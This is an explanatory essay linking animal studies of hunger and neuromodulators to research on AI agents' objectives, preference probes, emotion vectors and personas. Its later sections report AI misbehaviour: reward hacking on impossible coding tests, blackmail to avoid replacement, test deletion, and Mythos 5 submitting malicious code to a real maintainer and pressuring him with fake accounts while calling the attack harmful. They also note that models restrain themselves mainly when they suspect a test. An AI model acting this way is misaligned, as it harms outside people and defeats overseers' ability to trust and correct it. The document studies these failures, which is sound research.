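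Nothing in the toy model is random, so with $h$ fixed at zero it would never switch, whereas worms switch with no visible cause. Adding random pushes that occasionally carry $x$ past zero would fix this. If the chance of a push doing so stayed constant, the durations would be exponential, as they are for dwelling. *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression* (2026) also says that the worm's switching can be modelled well by a dynamical system, of which this equation is a very small example. The light experiments fit the toy model's prediction that a brief push can have a lasting effect. Showing hysteresis itself would need a further test, in which an experimenter slowly raises and lowers a food odour and compares the concentrations at which the worms switch.

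### How hunger changes a choice

Roaming and dwelling are different ways of looking for food. Hunger can go further and reverse an animal's choice between food and safety. Suppose that crossing a field offers food worth 5 at a danger of 8, and that the animal scores the crossing as

$$U = w_F \times 5 - w_D \times 8,$$

where $w_F$ and $w_D$ are the weights that it gives to food and danger. Staying put scores zero. A sated animal with weights of 0.2 and 1 scores the crossing at 1 − 8 = −7 and stays. A hungry one with weights of 2 and 0.5 scores it at 10 − 4 = +6 and goes. The field holds as much food and as much danger as before.

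In this example the weight on food matters more. If only the weight on food changed, the score would be +2 and the animal would still go, but if only the weight on danger changed, the score would be −3 and it would stay. An observer who sees the animal cross can't tell which weight changed, so experiments have to separate them.

Bodas and colleagues built a narrow arena in which a fly had to cross an electrified grid to reach yeast. About 70 per cent of flies starved for 24 hours crossed within five minutes, but only a small fraction of fed flies did. When there was no food to smell, the starved flies also stayed away from the grid. This matches the formula, in which crossing without food scores −4 even for a hungry animal.

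The recordings show that the formula is too simple, because hunger lowers the weight on danger only when there is also a sign of food. A small group of neurons called FB2B responds to the shock and drives the fly away from it. These neurons responded equally strongly in fed and starved flies when there was no smell of food, but much more weakly in starved flies when there was. Leucokinin conveys hunger by raising the gain of the food-smelling neurons, which inhibit FB2B. Artificially activating the leucokinin neurons made fed flies cross more often, but only if they could smell food.

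Mice behave similarly. Kamath, Lodder and colleagues (2025), in *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling*, trained mice to collect drops of a sweet drink, then added a mechanical "monster" that charged noisily whenever a mouse crossed an invisible line. Sated mice almost stopped collecting, while hungry ones kept collecting. Since hungry mice had also collected more before the monster was added, their persistence might reflect appetite alone.

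A second experiment used an unfamiliar object instead of food. Hungry mice explored it for longer and turned their tails towards it more, which mice tend to do when they are less wary. As a mouse retreats from such an object, dopamine rises in the tail of the striatum, a region that responds to threats. This rise was smaller on average in hungry mice. When the experimenters used light to release dopamine there, hungry mice explored the object less, but immediately afterwards they ate as much as other hungry mice. The treatment restored some of their caution without reducing their appetite, which is good evidence that the two weights are at least partly separate in the brain.

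Hunger's effect on risk is also graded. Worms cross a ring of aversive sugar solution to reach a food odour more often after only 30 minutes without food, and *Metabolic state modulates risky foraging behavior* (2026) reports a larger effect after three hours than after one. A gradual change in the weights can still change the choice abruptly, because the animal crosses as soon as the score passes zero. An observer who recorded only whether the animal crossed might mistake this gradual change for a switch between two modes.

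### Doya's proposal

In the mice, hunger may have affected learning as well as the weights. Dopamine rose about as much in hungry animals as in sated ones during their first few encounters with the object, but the rise faded faster in the hungry ones, possibly because they learned sooner that the object was harmless. The neuroscientist Kenji Doya proposed in 2002 that controlling learning is one of the main functions of neuromodulators.

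Doya's proposal starts from reinforcement learning, in which an agent keeps an estimate $V$ of the future reward that it can expect from each situation. After each step it compares the estimate with what happened:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V_{\text{next}} - V, \qquad V \leftarrow V + \alpha\delta$$

The prediction error $\delta$ is positive when things go better than expected. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. To choose an action, the agent turns estimated values $Q$ into probabilities proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $\beta$ is the inverse temperature. Engineers often tune $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ by hand. Doya suggested that brains adjust them chemically and matched each quantity with one modulator, as OIST's *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, a chapter of his own textbook, explains:

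| Neuromodulator | Quantity | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Prediction error $\delta$ | The agent raises its estimate |
| Serotonin | Discount factor $\gamma$ | Distant rewards count for more |
| Noradrenaline | Inverse temperature $\beta$ | The agent picks the best-looking option more consistently |
| Acetylcholine | Learning rate $\alpha$ | New experience replaces old sooner |

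Changing the discount factor $\gamma$ can immediately reverse an agent's ranking of two options. Suppose the agent must choose between a reward of 4 now and one of 10 after ten steps. With $\gamma = 0.95$ the later reward is worth 6.0, so the agent prefers it, but with $\gamma = 0.85$ it is worth only 2.0 and the agent prefers the immediate reward. Raising $\beta$ makes the agent choose the higher-valued option more often, but doesn't change which option that is. If two options have values of 1 and 0, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 5 increases the share of choices that go to the better one from 73 to 99 per cent. The prediction error and the learning rate change the value estimates, which affects later choices.

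Dopamine's entry in the table is the best supported. *Dopamine and serotonin differentially associated with reward and punishment processes in humans* (2025), a meta-analysis, found that boosting dopamine improves learning from reward. Acetylcholine's entry has partial support from *Accumbal acetylcholine signals associative salience during learning* (2025), which found that acetylcholine changes in one brain region of rats fit a quantity that sets how fast the animals learn. But acetylcholine isn't the only chemical involved in setting the learning rate. *Methamphetamine-induced adaptation of learning rate dynamics depend on baseline performance* (2025) reports that in people, methamphetamine, which acts on dopamine and noradrenaline, reduced the influence of surprising outcomes on the learning rate.

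OIST's chapter cites proposals that brief bursts of activity in the neurons that release noradrenaline help an animal settle on the best option, while steady activity encourages it to try others. If so, the timing of the release matters as well as the amount.

The proposal has been hardest to reconcile with the evidence on serotonin, although the early results were encouraging. Serotonin neurons fire while a rat waits for food, and stimulating them makes mice wait longer. But Doya and colleagues report that the effect was greatest when a reward was likely but its timing uncertain. If serotonin simply raised the discount factor, it should make mice more patient about delayed rewards in general. The effect also depended on where the serotonin acted. Stimulating the fibres that reach the orbitofrontal cortex lengthened waiting nearly as much as stimulating the source, whereas stimulating those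 in the nucleus accumbens did not lengthen it. A model in which serotonin makes the mouse more confident that the reward will come reproduced these results better.

Studies disagree about whether serotonin is involved in learning from reward. The meta-analysis linked serotonin in humans to learning from punishment but found no link with learning from reward. Weiler, in *Dopamine and serotonin work in opposition to shape learning*, describes research in which learning from reward needed both chemicals, which had opposing effects. The meta-analysis also found that both dopamine and serotonin made people value rewards more when getting them took time or effort, so patience does not depend on serotonin alone.

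By 2021, Doya and colleagues had a broader conjecture that serotonin signals how much time and how many resources are available. An animal with plenty of time can learn slowly, explore, plan further ahead and avoid gambles. On this view, one chemical shifts several of the table's quantities together, so the one-to-one pairing of 2002 no longer holds. The conjecture covers more of the evidence but is harder to refute, because almost any change in behaviour could follow from having more time. Doya and colleagues acknowledge that many observations do not fit it.

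### Why no chemical corresponds to a single state

In their review, *A dynamical systems view of neuroethology* (2022), the zebrafish researchers Jennifer Li and Drew Robson object more generally to pairing chemicals with functions. Robson says in the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics' *Researchers propose a dynamical systems view of internal brain states across species* (2022) that there is "not a simple one-to-one mapping" between a set of neuromodulatory neurons and a behavioural state. He and Li propose instead that the levels of several interacting modulators define a many-dimensional space. Each state is a point in that space, with paths to other states. States can also be nested. For example, a young zebrafish exploits a food source for minutes, and within that state it goes through hunting sequences that last seconds.

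Serotonin is an example of this in both worms and mice. In worms, serotonin from the NSM neurons causes dwelling, but serotonin from another pair, the ADF neurons, has no apparent effect on dwelling. The ADF neurons instead take part in the choice between food and safety. *Intestinal pathogens override hunger-driven decision-making via immune regulation of central serotonin signaling* (2026) shows that a gut infection acts through them to make hungry worms as cautious as well-fed ones. In mice, stimulating certain serotonin neurons makes the animal move more when it hangs by its tail and less when it stands in an open box. Doya and colleagues also describe serotonin neurons that respond in opposite ways to something unpleasant, depending on whether they project to the orbitofrontal cortex or to the central amygdala.

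We would therefore learn little about an animal's state by measuring the total serotonin in its brain. More specific interventions can still have predictable effects, as when worms began to dwell after a minute of light, but predicting them requires knowing which cells release the chemical, which cells receive it and what the animal is doing at the time.

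## What an agent's effective objective is, and when it has changed

A hungry mouse that explores a strange object for longer than a fed mouse may care less about danger, or it may have learned sooner that the object is harmless. Changes in an AI agent's behaviour are ambiguous in the same way. To show that the agent now pursues a different objective, researchers need a measure of what it pursued before and a way to rule out other explanations.

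An agent's choices determine its effective objective, so experimenters measure it by offering two options at a time. They record which one the agent takes, and repeat this for many pairs. From the record they estimate a utility for each option, a number for how strongly the agent favours it. Real agents are not perfectly consistent, and a method named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone allows for that. It assumes that the utility of option $i$ varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$. The agent then chooses $i$ over $j$ with probability

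$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. If both variances are 1, an option whose mean is 1 higher than its rival's wins 76 per cent of the time, and one whose mean is 3 higher wins 98 per cent. The fitting software searches for the means and variances that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

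The formula uses only the differences between means, so adding 10 to all of them changes nothing. It therefore makes sense to compare two fits by their rankings or their correlation, not number by number. The procedure also returns a ranking for an agent that picks A over B, B over C and C over A, although no ranking describes such an agent. The result should predict choices left out of the fit before anyone calls it an objective.

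Suppose an agent's utilities are 2 for fixing a bug, 1 for writing a poem, 0 for translating a letter and −3 for writing a threat. The utility of writing a threat then rises to 3 while the others stay the same. The correlation between the old and new utilities is −0.48, which suggests a general reversal, but the agent still ranks the other three tasks exactly as before. The correlation should therefore be reported alongside the individual utilities. It also needs a baseline, because fitted utilities move a little even when nothing relevant has changed. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) fitted utilities for Google's open model Gemma-3-27B without any persona prompt, and again after telling it that it was a helpful assistant. The two sets correlated at 0.975, so a drop to 0.9 would be meaningful in that model.

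### Other reasons for a changed choice

A coding agent that used to fix bugs might start deleting the tests that expose them. This could happen in four ways without any change in its objective.

| What changed | How it would lead to deleted tests | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The agent takes the tests to be out of date | State the true result of each option and offer the choice again |
| Abilities | The agent can no longer find the bug | Offer a finished fix that it only has to accept |
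| Instructions | Someone asked for a clean test report by noon | Withdraw or reverse the request and leave the rest alone |
| Style | The agent only talks about deleting tests, and still fixes the bugs | Ignore the prose and compare the files |

If the agent keeps deleting tests through all of this, its objective has probably changed. Beliefs are the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because an agent may read a correction without accepting it.

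When an agent follows instructions, whether its objective has changed seems to depend on how the experimenter describes its options. An obedient agent that writes poems on Monday and tax advice on Tuesday, as its user asks, has reversed its ranking of poems and tax advice. But if the experimenter lists the options as "what the user asked for" and "something else", the ranking is the same on both days.

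### Can any change be redescribed away?

A critic can turn that observation into a general argument against the idea of a changed objective:

1. An agent's effective objective is whichever ranking best predicts its choices.
2. An agent that chooses differently in two states, such as fed and hungry, follows a ranking $U_1$ in one and $U_2$ in the other.
3. We can always write a single function $U(o, s)$ of the outcome $o$ and the state $s$ that equals $U_1$ in the first state and $U_2$ in the second.
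4. This function predicts every choice that the two rankings predict, and it never changes. Only $s$ changes.
5. Two descriptions that predict the same choices are equally good accounts of the objective.

No record of choices could then show that an objective had changed. The argument is attractive in the case of hunger. It seems more natural to say that a mouse always acts to stay alive than that it acquires new goals before every meal. On this view, hunger makes the mouse give more weight to food and less to danger because staying alive now requires it.

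Premises 1 to 4 are acceptable, and the third is only bookkeeping. Premise 5 holds for choices already recorded but not for the next one. With ten tasks and two states, the combined function contains twenty numbers, ten for each state. An experimenter who has tested the agent only in the first state knows ten of them, and learning that a single fixed function exists does not reveal the other ten. Saying that the agent has "the same objective" in both states therefore predicts nothing that the two separate rankings did not.

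Describing an agent as having one objective, with its internal state as an input, works better when the state enters by a simple rule. In the hunger calculation, two weights per state were enough to predict whether the animal would cross a field with any amount of food and any level of danger, including fields where it had not been tested. The one-objective description is better there because it carries over to new cases. Whether to speak of one objective or two is therefore partly an empirical question, and it depends on whether a rule learned in some states and situations predicts choices in others.

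Whether we describe an agent as having one objective or two matters most when someone has tested it in one state and is about to use it in another. A developer who measures a model's choices in fresh conversations learns $U_1$. If the choices reverse after fifty messages, $U_1$ won't predict them, even if a single function covers both cases. Either description will do when testers can see what sets the state. If a company's system prompt tells a chatbot to play a pirate, for example, they can run the model with that prompt. How the agent treats the change also helps decide between the descriptions. A person who packs lunch after breakfast is acting for a hungrier later self, which suggests a single objective covering both states. An agent that, in one state, undoes what it did in the other, or tries to prevent its return to the other, is better described by two. An experimenter could test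 for this by letting the agent, in its first state, choose what it will be able to do in the second.

### A direction that tracks preference

If one objective took the state as an input, some of the mechanisms the model uses to choose should stay the same when the state changes. Gilg and colleagues found some evidence of this. They gave Gemma-3-27B and a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, pairs of tasks and let each model choose which one to complete. The pairs were drawn from 6,000 tasks, ranging from ordinary user requests and competition mathematics to harmful requests. After fitting a utility to every task, they trained a linear probe to predict that utility from the residual stream at the end of the user's message. The probe's weights form a direction in activation space, which they call the preference vector.

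On tasks outside the training set, the probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When a whole topic was left out of training, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87. A probe might achieve correlations this high by recognising kinds of task, without detecting how the model values them. A second probe, trained on the output of a separate text-encoding model to test this possibility, did worse. Another test changed the models' preferences while keeping the tasks the same. Telling a model that it adored cheese raised the probe's scores for tasks about cheese, and across many such prompts the shifts in score correlated with the shifts in choice at about 0.95.

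The steering experiment in Gemma added the preference vector to one layer's activations for the words of one task and subtracted it from those for the other. The strongest steering used a vector six per cent of the average size of the activations at that layer. As steering went from fully against a task to fully in its favour, Gemma's chance of choosing that task rose from about 1 per cent to about 99 per cent. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The range of strengths was chosen after the results were known, partly to exclude strengths that made the output incoherent, but an effect this large hardly depends on that choice.

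This kind of steering changes a choice but doesn't necessarily change the objective, just as sweetening one of two drinks changes which one a mouse takes without changing what the mouse likes. A changed objective should alter how the model scores options that haven't been tampered with.

Persona prompts change an agent's effective objective. Gilg and colleagues compared the default Assistant with six prompted personas, among them a mathematician, a contrarian and an evil character. The evil persona's utilities correlated with the Assistant's at −0.146, so the two rankings are closer to unrelated than to reversed, although the two have opposite preferences on harmful tasks. The probe was trained only on the Assistant, yet its readings of the evil persona's activations correlated with that persona's own utilities at +0.243. This suggests that the probe doesn't simply measure what the Assistant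 would like, because such a probe should have failed on the evil persona.

A second test used 500 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. The researchers took each reading with a completed answer to the request already in the model's context. For the Assistant, harmful tasks scored 4.52 lower than harmless ones, and for the evil persona they scored 1.15 higher. The text encoder's probe gave harmful tasks the lower score in both cases, so the wording of the conversation alone does not seem to explain the reversal.

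The same direction also steered all six prompted personas, moving their chance of choosing the favoured task from about 5 to about 95 per cent on average. It could even make the evil persona choose a harmless task, which counts against the idea that the direction merely strengthens obedience to the persona prompt. In open-ended conversation, steering along it made the evil persona more evil but did not make the Assistant measurably more evil.

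For Gemma, then, the redescription has some physical basis. Different personas seem to share part of the machinery that marks options as attractive, and the active persona helps determine which options it marks. This makes such a probe hard to use as an alarm, because a high reading shows that the active persona favours an option, whatever that option is.

It is uncertain how far this goes. A correlation of 0.243 accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the evil persona's utilities. The reversal for harmful tasks appeared only in Gemma, and only when the reading was taken after the model's answer. In Qwen, and at the end of the user's message in both models, the gap between harmful and harmless tasks shrank but did not reverse. Gilg and colleagues found no comparable effect when they steered Qwen with the methods they tried. A probe trained on the default Qwen was almost useless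 on a version fine-tuned to be a sadist, and vice versa. They suggest that a smaller model may have to represent several personas' preferences in shared dimensions, while a larger one can keep them separate. A persona trained into the weights may also differ from a prompted one, and nobody has yet separated the two explanations.

### Emotion vectors and choice

Fear changes many of an animal's choices at once. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a search for states with a similar effect in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers listed 171 emotion words, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding", and had the model write short stories about characters who felt each one. They then ran the stories through the model and extracted a characteristic pattern of activations for each emotion, called an emotion vector.

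The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user said they had taken a dose of a painkiller and asked for advice, and the researchers varied only the size of the dose. As it approached a lethal amount, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. The researchers also offered the model pairs of activities from a list of 64, some appealing and some repugnant, such as helping to defraud elderly people. The emotion vectors' activity while the model read an option strongly predicted how much it preferred that option, and pleasant emotions went with stronger preference. Steering with a pleasant emotion while the model read an option also made it prefer that option more. As in the Gemma experiment, the researchers were changing how one option looked to the model, so this is evidence about how the model evaluates options and not yet about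 a change of objective.

Their work on desperation comes closer. They gave the model programming tasks whose requirements no honest solution could meet. In one, it had to add up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The tests shared a mathematical property, which the model used to write a shortcut that passed them without solving the general problem. Activation of the "desperate" vector was low at the first attempt, rose after each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating, and fell once the tests passed. Across a set of similar tasks, steering with the "desperate" vector increased cheating, and steering with the "calm" vector reduced it.

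The tone of the model's writing was a poor indicator of whether it was cheating. When the researchers suppressed the "calm" vector, the model cheated and its writing included outbursts in capital letters. When they amplified the "desperate" vector, cheating rose just as much, but the reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical. A monitor looking for signs of agitation would have missed the cheating in those cases.

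The "desperate" vector also made the model more likely to resort to blackmail. In a fictional company, the model, acting as an email assistant, learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Without the vector, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22 per cent of runs over a set of such scenarios, though the released version rarely does. A moderate amount of anger also increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. This might reflect a new aim or just worse planning.

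The same question applies to the cheating. Desperation may increase the weight the model gives to passing the tests relative to solving the problem, or it may strengthen the model's belief that no honest solution exists. Experimenters could help separate these explanations by having the model choose between two finished programs, telling it accurately what each one does, and repeating the choice with and without steering.

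Anthropic reports that the vectors are mainly "local", meaning that they encode the emotion relevant to what the model is writing or about to write, rather than tracking Claude's own state over time. When Claude writes a story, they follow the character's emotions, and they may return to Claude's at the end. In the blackmail scenario, the "desperate" vector fell back to its usual level as soon as the model resumed sending ordinary emails. Claude can reread all of its failed attempts at every token, so the vector could rise over successive failures without an internal running total. The flies' alarm also grew as the shadow passed repeatedly, but they needed something inside them to add up the shadows.

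### Saying something without believing it

A model role-playing Charles Darwin may insist that light travels through an invisible ether, either because its beliefs have changed or only because it is speaking as Darwin would. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tried to tell these explanations apart in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, using 15 personas from the past, ten historical figures and five general types.

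They trained a probe on plain true and false statements and scaled it so that false statements scored 0 on average and true ones scored 1. Then they scored claims that are false today but that the persona would have accepted. They also ran two behavioural tests. In the first, they presented the claim as the model's own statement and challenged it by saying many experts disagreed. In the second, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim, to see whether the model would reason from it.

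Simple instructions were enough for the act, since Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as the persona every time. Yet prompts and examples placed in the context hardly changed the truth scores. The researchers then compared three kinds of training. One was fine-tuning on 300 answers in character. Another was Open Character Training, a longer procedure that teaches a model a written description of a character and then trains it on its own reflections in that role. The third produced emergent misalignment, broad bad behaviour that follows training on narrow bad examples, in this case mainly harmful medical advice. The results for Llama were:

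| Training | Rise in truth score of the false claims | Stood by the claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After the lightest training, the model often withdrew the false claim while still speaking as the character. Open Character Training went further and made the model deny modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did.

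The bottom row needs some care because it concerns different claims. Its truth score comes from falsehoods about historical atrocities and their perpetrators, while its other two figures cover a mixture of 13 kinds of statement. But Sturgeon and colleagues trained a character with the same method and amount of data as the misaligned model, and the misaligned model still moved further. The probe may also be measuring how plausible or coherent a statement is, rather than belief. Its scores predicted which claims a role-playing model would defend, but only weakly (a correlation of 0.21).

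So when a prompted persona makes different choices, a change in what the model treats as true is probably not the main reason. With emergent misalignment, that explanation remains possible. If such a model recommends something harmful, it may favour the harm, or it may have come to believe some of the falsehoods that would justify it. Experimenters can't tell which from its choices unless they also state the consequences of each option.

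### The attack that Mythos 5 called harmful

In the incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, a model's statements did not match its actions. In July 2026 the institute asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data (the flag) from a simulated network in a cybersecurity exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had deliberately left internet access on, and in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. It called its targets "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*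 (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode without internet access. They summarised the transcript up to just before the model submitted the code and added up to 16 corrections, including that the maintainer's account was long-standing, that the attack would land on real people and that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets. From each version, they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it about the situation. After about four corrections, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still went on attacking or preparing an attack in every run.

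False beliefs therefore don't seem to explain the attack, at least if the model's answers reflect what it believed while working. The answers also contradict its conduct less directly than they seem to, because an agent can correctly describe an act as harmful and still rank getting the flag above avoiding the harm. The finding shows that a model's stated judgement is a poor measure of its effective objective. To show that the objective itself differed between the two situations, the researchers would also have needed to compare the model's choices, for example by asking Mythos 5, away from the task, to decide whether the attack should proceed.

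Instructions are also part of the explanation. The corrected summary still listed steps of the attack under its ranked plans, even though it included a correction that this route would not lead to the flag. An agent that cared only about the flag and believed the summary should have dropped the route. Mythos 5 may have disbelieved the correction, or it may have treated its earlier plan as something to carry out. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the attacks fell from all runs to three in 25. Most runs therefore pass the test for a changed instruction, because the attacks stopped when the instruction changed, but the three that continued are harder to explain.

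Järviniemi and colleagues also asked Mythos 5 the same questions after every turn of the attack, with all 16 corrections in place. The longer Mythos 5 had been attacking, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated and that the attack would help. A second model judged that the results of Mythos 5's actions were evidence against this shift in 18 of 25 runs and supported it in only one. Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for its answers. In 90 per cent of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, it cited a configuration file for AI coding tools, which many human programmers keep. Every argument that the researchers classed as invalid favoured the view that the maintainer was not real.

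They call this motivated reasoning, and suggest that training may have rewarded conclusions that let a model finish its task. If they are right, the test for beliefs is much less informative, because the objective helps produce the beliefs and can replace one that an experimenter has corrected. This drift also looks more like a persistent state than the gap between answering and acting does. That gap followed a difference in the prompt, whereas here the model's answer to the same question changed as the attack went on, without new evidence to justify the change. However, the growing record of the attack was in the model's context throughout, and the experiment does not show whether anything beyond that text caused the drift.

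Mythos 5 was an extreme case, but five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked in situations where they had answered that doing so would harm a real person. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5.

They also ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, and Anthropic's Opus 5 in 1 per cent. When they held back, Opus 5's reasoning mostly cited harm or the limits of the task, while Mythos 5's mostly cited obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. Their behaviour looks the same in runs where neither attacks, but Mythos 5 may have lacked only the ability, and might have attacked if there had been an easier route. Anthropic's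 later models attacked less, and Opus 5.5 never delivered an attack. These models also recognised far more often that they were in a test of alignment, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2 per cent of runs, so their restraint may depend on believing they are being tested.

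## Personas in language models and how they drift

A prompt alone gave Gemma an evil persona whose preferences hardly resembled the Assistant's. In February 2026, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set out the persona selection model, a theory of why one network can play so many characters. During pre-training, a model learns to imitate many real and fictional characters, because predicting the text of a novel or a forum argument requires anticipating what the people in it will say. Post-training then selects one of these characters, the Assistant, and refines it. On this theory, a chatbot's behaviour depends mostly on what that character is like.

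Much of the idea dates from 2022 and 2023, when Jacob Andreas, Murray Shanahan and colleagues, and the pseudonymous writer janus described language models as simulators of many characters. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) presents the newer theory as an extension of theirs, with the stronger claim that post-training only selects and refines these characters. If so, the base model should already contain the ingredients of the Assistant, and researchers can look for them there.

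Marks and colleagues describe the selection in terms of probability. Pre-training leaves the model with many hypotheses about the Assistant, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative, and each training example then counts as evidence:

$$P(\text{character} \mid \text{examples}) \propto P(\text{character}) \times P(\text{examples} \mid \text{character})$$

Suppose the odds start at 99 to 1 in favour of a careful programmer over a saboteur, and a saboteur is ten times as likely to have written each training example. After two examples the odds are about even, and after four they are about 100 to 1 in favour of the saboteur. Marks and colleagues think the strictest version of this view, in which fine-tuning only reweights hypotheses, is probably too strong.

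Training never reduces the hypotheses about who is speaking to a single character, so the text of a conversation can keep changing how likely each one is. On this account, drift needs no special mechanism, because a long, strange conversation adds evidence about the character, and that evidence stays in the context.

### Evidence for selection

Some of the best evidence comes from fine-tuning that changes a model's behavior beyond what the training examples covered. After researchers trained a model to use archaic bird names, it began to answer unrelated questions as if it were in the nineteenth century, for example by saying that the United States has 38 states. Another team trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model had seen no examples of Pangolin speaking German, but it answered in German when told to respond as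 Pangolin. Both results make sense if the model learns facts about a character as well as habits of speech.

The theory can explain such results a little too easily. For example, after training on insecure code, a model showed emergent misalignment and expressed a wish to harm people. If the training had produced only a bad programmer, the theory could have explained that too, because most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious. It would have been harder for the theory to explain a different result from the bird names, but predictions made in advance would be more convincing.

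This complaint applies less to evidence from inside the networks. Features found in a base model mostly keep their meaning after post-training, and in one comparison fewer than 1 per cent of features were specific to the post-trained model. In GPT-4o, a feature that strongly controls emergent misalignment also activates on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training documents. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions for character traits from copies of a model saved early in pre-training, and these directions still steered the same traits in the finished model.

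So the Assistant draws on features learned in pre-training, although this doesn't show that the complete Assistant was learned then. Marks and colleagues warn that features inherited from pre-training may be easier for researchers to interpret than new ones. If so, the known features would make the theory look better than it is.

Models also behave in ways that no human character would. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it does, answered "No", and then apologized and said the equation was true. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was trying to portray a consistent character and did it badly. That may be right, but the theory is difficult to refute if it can explain any unhumanlike behaviour as a failed portrayal.

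### Goals that belong to no character

Marks and colleagues are confident that personas are an important part of how current assistants work, but unsure how much else is involved. One possibility is that the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. The rival view, named after a monster called a shoggoth, is that post-training also gives the network its own goals, and that it plays the Assistant only to achieve them. Such a network could stop acting as the Assistant in an unfamiliar situation.

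The rival view has a precedent in reinforcement learning, which has produced superhuman chess and Go players from random weights, without any human games to imitate. Goal-directed behaviour therefore does not need characters. Marks and colleagues reply that a language model can already simulate people with goals, and that training will probably reuse this ability because that is the easier solution. Their reply gets weaker as post-training gets longer and its tasks become less like conversation. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, but Marks and colleagues had not noticed the theory becoming a worse guide that year, though they call this an intuition.

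An intermediate view is that the network has a simple mechanism, called a router, for choosing characters. If a developer trains a chatbot to keep users engaged, the network might learn to switch characters until one holds the user's attention, even if no character has that goal. A researcher who measured each character's preferences separately would miss the system's effective objective.

In one experiment, the Assistant's preferences showed up in text the model wrote as the user. The researchers wrote the start of a user's message, which said a coin toss would decide between two tasks, and stopped just before the result. Heads meant a probability puzzle, and tails meant a plan to poison a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. The preference appeared across 50 versions of the text, including versions with the two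 sides swapped, while the base model typically gave each side about half the probability.

This evidence counts against the idea that a post-trained model is still a pure predictor of text, since a fair coin's odds don't depend on whether poison is at stake. It does not establish that the network has its own goals. The Assistant's traits may instead carry over to every character the model writes, or the model may have learned to predict stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would prefer.

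The Assistant may be poorly defined. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises a 2025 essay by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who argued that developers had created an underspecified fictional character and that models fill the gaps with whatever patterns are in their training data.

### Mapping the characters

*The Assistant Axis*, which Lu and colleagues published in January 2026, looks for the Assistant's place among other characters in three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers built the map as follows:

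1. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they listed 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and hive, and wrote five system prompts for each.
2. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role.
3. Another language model judged whether each answer was fully in character, partly in character or neither. The researchers discarded the last group.
4. They averaged the activations in the middle of the network over all the words of the remaining answers. The result is a role vector. Full and partial performances of a role got separate vectors, so each model had between 377 and 463.
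5. They did the same for the model answering as itself.

They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then repeats this for directions at right angles to those already found. Four directions captured 70 per cent of the variation among role vectors in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. These numbers are small for vectors with thousands of entries, although averaging over so many answers had already removed most of the variation unrelated to character. In ordinary conversations, the persona directions accounted for only 19 to 34 per cent of the variation in activations.

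The first direction was nearly the same in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were towards one end, and bards, ghosts and other fantastical figures were towards the other. The default Assistant was almost at the evaluators' end, 3 per cent of the way in from the most extreme role, but was somewhere in the middle on the other leading directions.

Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis more directly, as a difference between two averages:

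$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{Assistant}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$$

The first term is the average activation of the default Assistant, and the second is the average over all fully played roles. In each model, this vector points in roughly the same direction as the first principal component (their cosine similarity is above 0.71 in the middle layer, where 1 means an identical direction). The projection of an activation onto the axis, $h \cdot v$, measures how Assistant-like the model is at that moment.

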